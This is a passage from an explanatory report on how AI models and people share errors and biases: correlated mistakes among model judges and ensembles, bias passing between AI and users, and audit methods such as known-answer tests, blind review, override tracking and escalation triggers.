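Shared mistakes also distort grading. Suppose a model grades two other models on 100 questions by comparing their answers with its own, 80 of which are right. Each of the two models answers 60 questions correctly, including 55 of the 80 that the grader gets right. On the questions that the grader gets wrong, the first model gives the same wrong answer as the grader 12 times and the second does so 4 times. The first therefore scores 67 and the second 59, although they are equally accurate.

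Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. Less accurate models scored too high, especially those from the same company as the grader, and more accurate models lost points on questions they got right and the grader got wrong.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The graders generally gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right against 41% for the smaller Qwen model. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. Choosing a grader from another company therefore doesn't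 guarantee a fair mark.

### Results for newer models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from nine independent judges of the same quality. In two similar tests, the best single model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But someone without the correct answers would not have known which model to pick.

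Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models averaged about 75%. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right on only 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

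At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user still has to know which one. A system that always outputs the answer of one of its members can't score higher than the share of questions that at least one member gets right. Chen measured this limit for 15 newer models on a mixture of fairly easy tests and found that it was 96.7%, while the best single model scored 92.3%. Four automatic methods of choosing a model for each question closed almost none of this gap.

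Chen then tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. With so few joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

A question that every model misses may itself be flawed. Of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test, two asked about a document that the models never saw, and one had an option with contradictory figures. People should therefore check such questions for flaws before treating them as evidence of a shared blind spot.

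*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that eight models had very similar patterns of deviation across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. These two deviated least, so they may have had less of a pattern to share.

### Ten copies in a prediction market

Prediction markets depend on traders who know different things, so copies of one model should make poor traders. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, trade under Hanson's market rule. Each question offered one true and one false answer. Each copy saw the current price, stated its confidence and bought if this was higher than the price.

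The market was right 67.6% of the time, give or take 5.2 points, compared with 70.2% for one copy answering alone. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right between 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, with no upward trend as the number of copies increased. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Begin and colleagues blame correlated errors between copies of a model on preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the one that people or another model preferred. To test this, they compared versions of a model saved before and after this training. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an openly released model, the error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80. For the 70-billion-parameter version, it rose from 0.47 to 0.75, while accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.1%.

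This is good evidence that preference training makes a model more consistent with itself. If a model always gives the same answer, its errors are perfectly correlated with those of its copies, however accurate it is. But the comparison doesn't explain why different companies' models share mistakes. The correlation between different models was 0.40, close to the 0.36 between copies of a model that had not had preference training. Training on similar text seems a more likely cause of the mistakes that different models share. The questions also came from a test built around common misconceptions, which probably made the errors more alike than they would be on ordinary forecasting questions.

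### Whether people adopt the models' errors

If many people consult the same model, their errors can become correlated too. The advice may make each person's estimate more accurate but the group's combined estimate less accurate. Suppose ten planners have no bias and independent errors with a variance of 64. They all consult an AI whose estimates are six days too short on average, with a variance of 16, and give its estimate a weight of 30%.

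| | Each planner's mean squared error | Error of the average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 64 | 6.4 |
| With the AI's advice | 36.0 | 7.8 |

The group's error rises because the AI's mistake is in all ten estimates. A manager who looked only at individual results would miss this, because each planner's error falls by nearly half. With a hundred planners, the group's error would rise from 0.6 to 5.0.

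The experiments with misleading medical advice showed that people shown a model's mistaken advice often follow it. Spiro looked for the same effect in a large group's forecasts, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the group's last forecast before that month with its first one after 1 February 2023.

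The group's forecasts moved towards what the models later predicted, but they also moved towards the true outcome, as expected when news arrives. After allowing for this, they moved towards the models' forecasts by 2.3% of the gap between the two (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%), or about half a point for a gap of 20 points. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of this size, so it can't rule out a small influence, though the interval makes a large one unlikely.

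The result is weak evidence about people today. It covers roughly the first three months after ChatGPT appeared, when few forecasters can have relied on it heavily, and it measures the models' influence using predictions from models that didn't exist yet. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the site uses the median of their forecasts, which would barely move if a few people copied an AI.

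Spiro then compared the errors of people and models by subject. Before ChatGPT, their errors across five subjects had a correlation of 0.87. For example, both groups strongly overestimated the chance of yes on technology questions. Afterwards the correlation fell to −0.28, although one would expect it to rise if people had been adopting the models' biases. Spiro suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training text. This is plausible, but five subjects are very few, and the change in correlation could easily have been due to chance. Surprising outcomes on the same questions would also have pushed the errors of people and models in the same direction.

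### Choosing judges who fail differently

Begin and colleagues reduced the error correlation from 0.68 to 0.40 by replacing copies of one model with different models, which made ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones instead of 1.4. Giving copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a measurable loss of accuracy. Making the copies' answers more random had a similar effect on the correlation but reduced accuracy by 4.4 points.

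Choosing models from different companies makes their errors only slightly less correlated. In Kohli's panel, errors had a correlation of about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel's value from 2.2 independent judges to 1.9. It is better to measure the differences between models directly. Tieman and Markou used a method based on file compression to compare how 38 models wrote their answers to open-ended prompts, then picked groups of five that wrote most differently. On other tests, majority votes by these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than those by equally capable groups.

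Giving a second model different documents may do more to correct shared errors than choosing a model from a different company. All 15 models in the Colombian test were wrong about the missing document, and adding more models would probably not have corrected them, but one model that had the document could have.

An organisation can also look for shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026) asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then as consistent as those of two models that are right.

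### When a less accurate judge is worth adding

A more independent judge is often a less accurate one, so a designer has to weigh the two. Suppose one AI checks another's claims. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, Gorbett and colleagues give the share of false claims that both accept as

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The table applies this to an AI that accepts 10% of false claims.

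| Second checker | Accepts false claims | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar model | 10% | 0.4 | 4.6% |
| Less accurate, more independent | 20% | 0.1 | 3.2% |
| Much less accurate, equally independent | 40% | 0.1 | 5.5% |

A checker that makes twice as many mistakes can therefore be the better choice, but one that makes four times as many is not. The less accurate checker may also reject more true claims, which somebody then has to review. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. This barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim, which depended more on differences in accuracy.

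For numerical estimates, the weight given to each judge matters as much as the choice of judge. Suppose an AI has no bias and an error variance of 16. A second AI is equally accurate, and its errors have a correlation of 0.7 with the first one's. A planner has an error variance of 64, but the planner's errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with those of either AI.

| Combination | Variance |
|---|---|
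| First AI alone | 16.0 |
| Two AIs, equal weights | 13.6 |
| First AI and planner, equal weights | 21.6 |
| First AI 80%, planner 20% | 13.8 |

Adding the planner to the first AI with a weight of 20% improves the result nearly as much as adding the second AI, even though the planner's errors are typically twice as large. With equal weights, adding the planner makes the result worse than using the first AI alone. If both AIs are already in use, giving the planner a weight of 20% lowers the variance to 12.3, while adding a third similar AI would lower it only to 12.8. An organisation can estimate these weights from past cases if it has recorded each judge's answer separately.

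Combining people with AI models reduces errors only if people fail on different cases from the models. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the sentence tests, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so a mistake that most people share could not count against them. In medicine, physicians often supplied diagnoses that older models had missed, but rarely did so in a newer comparison.

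Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on about 29 of those (9.1%). They disagreed on the other 681, and their majority was wrong on about 251. Sending people only the disagreements, as the hybrid confirmation tree does with one person and one AI, would give them a chance to correct about nine in ten errors, but they would never see the 29 on which every model agreed. To find such errors, an organisation also has to have people check a random sample of the unanimous cases. At this error rate, a sample of 50 would contain four or five errors.

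## Finding and correcting bias in use

Checking a sample of cases on which the people and models all agreed finds shared errors only if the checker has better information than they had. An organisation therefore needs to compare their judgments with something independent of them, such as answers it already knows or records of what happened later.

### Known-answer cases

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) mixes such cases into the daily work of its airport screeners. Its Threat Image Projection system adds images of guns and explosives to X-rays of passengers' bags. Managers review the results every month, and screeners who spot too few of the added images must take extra training, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office.

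This method can reveal errors that people and AI share, because the correct answer comes from neither of them. But like the planted errors that give workers a reason to check AI advice, it covers only the faults somebody thought to plant. It also tests only part of the procedure. A projected gun tests whether the screener notices a gun on the screen, but not whether the machine would produce a clear image of a real one. The TSA therefore also runs about 6,500 tests a year in which it sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items. Organisations should also plant some harmless cases that look suspicious, because otherwise staff could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

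### Blind repeat review

To find errors that nobody thought to plant, an organisation can draw finished cases at random and have someone judge them again without seeing the first decision or the AI's answer. If the same person judges a case twice, any disagreement is noise. If a different person reviews it, disagreements also reflect differences in standards. To catch a mistake that both people would make, the reviewer needs better evidence, such as a biopsy result or the original documents behind an AI summary.

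Suppose 2% of decisions are wrong. The chance that a random sample of n cases contains no errors is 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, this has to be 0.05 or less, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3,

which means 149 cases. Most other aims need larger samples:

| Aim, if 2% of decisions are wrong | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Find at least one error, with a perfect reviewer | 149 |
| Find at least one error, with a reviewer who catches 80% of them | 186 |
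| Estimate the error rate to within one percentage point | about 750 |
| Detect that the rate is 4% for another group of people | about 1,140 from each group |

The last figure gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the second group makes up a tenth of all cases, a simple random sample would need more than 11,000 cases to include enough from that group. Sampling each group separately would require far fewer cases.

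Reviewers also make mistakes. If 1,000 decisions include 20 errors, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and disputes 2% of correct decisions will flag 16 errors and about 20 correct decisions. Someone with better evidence should settle these disagreements before the organisation calculates an error rate.

### Many judges on the same case

Having many people judge the same cases separates noise from bias. Suppose 20 insurance staff each estimate the cost of the same claims. On a typical claim, their estimates have a standard deviation of £3,000. This measures the noise, and calculating it doesn't require knowing what the claims actually cost. If the claims turn out to cost £2,000 less than the average estimate, the bias is £2,000. The mean squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared, or 4 + 9 = 13 million squared pounds. Noise accounts for more than two-thirds of this, so training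 staff to give lower estimates would leave most of the error.

This kind of audit can also find bias against a group when nobody knows the right answer. The organisation gives some judges one version of a case and others a version that differs only in one detail, such as the applicant's sex. A consistent difference between the two sets of answers must come from that detail. The AI can judge both versions too. But the audit misses bias that works through other details, such as an address. People who know they are being audited may also take more care than usual.

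### Later outcomes

Outcomes can expose a mistake that every judge made, if the organisation waits long enough. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. Among people in the same risk group, the study found no racial difference in reoffending over short periods. In the low-risk group, a difference became detectable after about nine months, so a court that checked the tool after six months would probably have found nothing wrong. The researchers suggest that differences in housing, employment and social support may contribute, in which case adjusting the algorithm would not remove the cause.

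### When people override AI unevenly

A fair algorithm can still lead to unfair results if people override it more often for one group than for another. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 60 of every 100 Black defendants and 60 of every 100 white defendants. Judges reject 10% of these recommendations for white defendants and 30% for Black defendants, and otherwise follow the tool. They release 54 of every 100 white defendants and 42 of every 100 Black defendants, a gap that an audit of the tool alone would miss.

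After Kentucky introduced a risk tool to reform bail, judges ignored its recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, according to research described in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). Racial disparities in release grew, and the total number of releases did not increase. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same risk score. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) also cites research finding that overrides more often favoured white defendants.

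Overrides can make a system fairer too. An algorithm in Pennsylvania recommended investigating reports of child neglect at different rates for Black and white children, and staff reduced the gap by taking the algorithm's limitations into account. In Virginia, following a sentencing tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges often departed from its recommendations.

The most rigorous evidence from courts shows no clear effect in either direction. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the first randomised field trial of a risk tool, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time and made about as many errors as judges who did not receive them. This held across race and gender. A 2024 review of 21 articles also found little evidence that such tools affected racial groups differently, though few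 of the studies were of high quality. Uneven overriding is therefore a problem in some courts but not inevitable, and each organisation has to measure its own overrides.

To find bias in how people use an AI, an organization has to record the AI's recommendation and the final decision separately. A difference in override rates does not prove bias, because people may know something relevant that the AI does not. A 2025 study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues found that some judges did better than the algorithm, and that these judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which was not a strong predictor of misconduct. Comparing overrides with outcomes can therefore help separate useful knowledge from prejudice or habit.

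Anyone checking for bias also has to choose a definition of fairness. Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 200 out of 1,000 in group B. In both groups, a tool flags 80% of those who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't, so its error rates are equal. But 80% of the people it flags in group A reoffend (400 of 500), compared with 50% in group B (160 of 320). When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool can't have equal error rates across groups and also be right equally often about the people it flags. An organisation that chooses its measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that makes the system look fair.

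### How bias passes between people and AI

Letting people override the AI is also a poor safeguard if they have learned its bias. Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* how a slight human bias can grow as it passes through an AI and back to people.

1. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.
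2. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers. On new sets, half of which were more sad, it chose "more sad" 65% of the time.
3. Another 50 people judged 300 sets. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. Their first answers were "more sad" 50% of the time before they met the AI and 61% by the last of six blocks.

People gave these first answers before seeing the AI's response to the same faces, so they must have learned its general tendency rather than copied its answers.

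Noise in people's answers can become systematic error in an AI trained on them, and this explains much of the AI's larger bias. When the researchers trained the model on correct answers, with 3% switched to create a slight bias, the model's bias was also 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. If nothing in an image predicts the answer, always giving the more common answer is right 53% of the time, while guessing evenly is right 50%.

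The model was much more biased than the people whose answers it was trained on, but it was also right more often, about 66% of the time compared with their 63%. A check of overall accuracy would therefore have missed the bias.

Bias did not grow in the same way when people learned from other people. A second group learned from the first group's answers, and a third group then saw the second group's answers, but the third group's bias did not change significantly. People changed their answer 33% of the time when an AI disagreed with them and 11% of the time when a person did. Labels also had an effect. People who saw the AI's answers but believed they were a person's ended up answering "more sad" 55% of the time, as did people who saw human answers labelled as an AI's.

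In another task, people estimated what share of dots was moving to the right. After working with an algorithm that overestimated by 25 percentage points, their own estimates rose by about 2 points. A separate group that spent longer with it ended with a bias of 5 points. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had equal effects.

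Glickman and Sharot also showed people pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures. Participants then picked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The share who picked the white man rose from 32% to 38%, with no such rise among people who saw abstract patterns instead.

The experiments covered only one round of the loop, because nobody trained a new AI on the third group's answers. They show that bias can grow at each step, but not that it would keep growing over further rounds. In real use, outcomes or complaints might correct it. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biased advice does feed back into AI in practice, by shaping decisions that later become training data. It cites hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased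 model matched its racial preferences almost exactly.

Two later sets of experiments support the claim that people absorb an AI's bias, though neither repeats the original design. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), 782 people chose character traits to suit strangers' faces. Advice that fitted gender stereotypes increased their own stereotyping, while advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it but had a weaker influence.

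Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether the bias lasts after the AI is removed. Their participants classified invented tissue samples, most of them with help from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one type. The researchers then switched the AI off. The table shows how often the 243 participants in the third experiment got that type wrong.

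| Group | With the AI on | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with a warning that AI can be wrong or biased | 32% | 15% |
| Never had AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people kept. This experiment is weak evidence for that because the difference between 24% and 15% was not statistically significant. The warning worked better in their second experiment, where warned participants made significantly fewer errors overall. A warning is worth including because it is easy to add, but many people will still follow the AI's mistakes.

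### When the measurements are wrong

Every check described so far can fail without anyone noticing, for example because the reference answers are wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and an AI trained on the same source gives the same 1,000 answers. It scores 100%, while an AI that gets every case right scores 98%. The British Post Office made a much more serious mistake of this kind with Horizon, an ordinary accounting system in use from 1999. It treated Horizon's figures as correct when they showed money missing, and more than 700 people who ran local branches were wrongly prosecuted.

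Outcome records can mislead when they cover only some cases. Suppose a tool rates 100 defendants as high-risk. Judges release the 40 who seem most reliable, and police rearrest 10 of them, or 25%. Nobody can observe what the other 60 would have done. If half of them would have been rearrested, the true rate for the whole group is 40%, so the records make the tool appear to overstate risk more than it does. A lender has the same problem, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

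Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this in a 2018 study of bail decisions, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. The courts assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore use the outcomes of people released by lenient judges to estimate what might have happened if strict judges had released similar people. They still had to rely on assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. A lender can get better evidence by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, if it can afford the losses.

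Even complete records may measure the wrong thing. Risk tools predict rearrest, which depends on where police look as well as on who commits crimes. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) found evidence that unequal arrest rates affected every tool it examined, and that the effect fell disproportionately on Black people. A tool can predict rearrests perfectly and still reproduce the bias in the arrest records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes that depend less on policing, such as whether a defendant came to court.

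Monitoring can also stop. GAO found that some airports had not reported how well their screeners detected the fictional threats. The causes were incompatible software and the lack of an automatic way to upload results, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Two years earlier, GAO (2014) had found that the TSA did not enforce its own rule requiring drills with mock explosives, and so lacked data on how well staff dealt with alarms from body scanners. The TSA later began sending its regional offices a monthly list of airports with missing data and asking those airports for an explanation, GAO reports. Other organisations can also investigate whenever results are missing.

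Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, used 36 publicly documented incidents to try to measure how common unnoticed failures are. In 19 of them (53%), no alert went off, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Five of the 19 were failures of the measuring system itself, which Bajaj classifies as silent by definition. Without them, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%.

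The 53% figure is only a rough guide. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone and then asked one outside engineer, whose own paper the study cites, to classify 20 of them. The two agreed on all 20 (a kappa of 1), but with so few incidents the true rate of agreement could be as low as 86%. The engineer also classified only the type of failure, so nobody tested the labels used to calculate the 53%. Failures that nobody discovered can't appear in such a collection, so the true share of silent failures may well be higher.

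### Who can change or stop the system

Finding a bias achieves little if nobody has the authority to act on it. Changing the system's decision threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another, so choosing the threshold is a value judgment. Someone accountable for the results, such as a hospital's medical director, should make that choice, not the software's supplier. Engineers can retrain the model, but someone outside their team should choose the test cases. Stopping the system may be urgent, so a person on duty should be able to do it without waiting for a committee. That person also needs a workable procedure for continuing without the AI.

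If the organisation sets triggers for action in advance, such as a number of serious errors, they need to cover gradual harm too. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of reporting rules on ten incidents and found that rules which judge each incident separately miss harm that accumulates. For example, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak, each of which might have counted as a moderate harm by itself. Gomez and colleagues recommend acting on abnormal changes in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud losses.

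Small samples make such changes hard to see. If an organisation reviews 149 cases a month and 2% of decisions are wrong, it will find about three errors in a typical month. An alarm set at eight errors will go off by chance in about 1% of months. But if the error rate doubles to 4%, the alarm will still go off in only about one month in four. If the organisation reviewed 600 cases a month and set the alarm at 21 errors, a 4% error rate would set it off in about three months out of four.

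Bajaj proposes a "failure budget", which is like the error budgets internet companies use but counts serious failures more heavily. Someone should check the calculation, because the paper's own example contains an error. A lending assistant with a budget of 1 per 1,000 requests has two failures with a combined weight of 5 in 100,000 requests. By the paper's formula, the assistant has used 5% of its budget, but the paper reports 50% and gives the assistant a warning.

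### Checking that the correction worked

After covert tests exposed weaknesses in 2015, the TSA put about 98% of its screeners through an eight-hour course. When GAO reviewed the TSA's training, the agency was surveying people after some courses but had not evaluated whether training improved its results. High attendance and good reviews do not show that screeners find more weapons after training.

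Comparing results before and after training can also mislead. Suppose 100 screeners all detect 80% of fictional threats, and each sees 20 a month. By chance, about nine of them will find 13 or fewer. If those nine take extra training, their average will return to about 80% the next month even if the course has no effect. A manager could avoid this mistake by randomly delaying the course by a month for some low scorers and comparing the two groups during that month.

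Tests of a corrected system also need new cases, because a retrained model may do well on the cases that revealed the fault and still fail on similar ones. If a perfect reviewer finds no errors in 299 randomly chosen cases, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate fell from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 cases from before the change and as many from after it. Testing whether staff catch errors takes far fewer known-answer cases, because each one contains a planted error. About 120 before the change and 120 after it are enough to detect a rise from 70% to 85% in the share of errors that staff catch. The organisation should calculate these results separately for each group the system affects, since a change that helps one group may harm another.

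People who worked with a biased AI may keep its bias even after the AI is retrained. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, participants who had used the biased AI without a warning still made four times as many errors on the affected samples as people who had never used it. An organisation can check for this by having staff judge the affected kind of case without AI and comparing their judgements with those of colleagues who never used the old version. If the two groups differ, the staff who used the old version need practice on those cases with correct answers, and their recent decisions should not be used to train the next model.
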